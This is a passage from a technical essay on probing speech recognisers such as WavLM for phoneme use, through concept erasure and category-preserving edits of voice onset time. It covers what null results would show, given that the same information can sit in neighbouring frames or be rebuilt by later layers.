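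Restoring the removed labels, as Elazar and colleagues did, would not help much in testing whether a speech recogniser uses phonemes. A recogniser given the correct phonemes can work out most of the spelling from them, whether or not it used phonemes before. Even in BERT, accuracy with 12 part-of-speech labels restored was 97.3%, higher than the original 94.1%.

A more revealing edit would keep the category but remove the detail within it. In the voice onset time example, the researcher could replace every v below 30 with 15, the average for /b/, and every other v with 65, the average for /p/. A model that needs only the category with its boundary at 30 would work as well as before. For comparison, the researcher could split the range at 50 and use the averages 25 and 75. This would change sounds between 30 and 50 from /p/ to /b/, so that model would make more errors.

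The continuous model would show the opposite pattern. If v is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average squared change is about 308 with the boundary at 30 and 208 with the boundary at 50, so the phonemically wrong boundary at 50 would do less damage. In a real model, researchers would also have to check that the category averages resemble representations that natural speech produces, since the model might fail only because the averages are unlike anything it has processed before.

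### What a null result would show

If a recogniser can still transcribe speech after phoneme information is deleted, it may not need phonemes, or it may have another copy of the information. Aparin and colleagues give redundancy as one reason they had to remove over a thousand sparse features to erase one vowel.

Some of the other copies may be in neighbouring frames, since WavLM represents the previous phone in different directions from the current one. Deleting the current phone's directions from every frame would leave these copies in place. Removing the current phone and two neighbours on each side could mean deleting up to 190 directions (5 × 38), about a quarter of the 768 dimensions in a smaller model. Deleting that many would probably cause much more unrelated damage.

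Later layers may also rebuild what an earlier deletion removed, as Krishnan and colleagues found with gender, so a null result from editing one layer is weak evidence. It would be stronger if the researcher deleted phoneme information at every layer and then confirmed that a nonlinear probe could not identify the phonemes in new recordings from either the edited frames or their neighbours. The researcher would also need to show that an edit of the same size can affect that recogniser, for instance by changing its language estimate.
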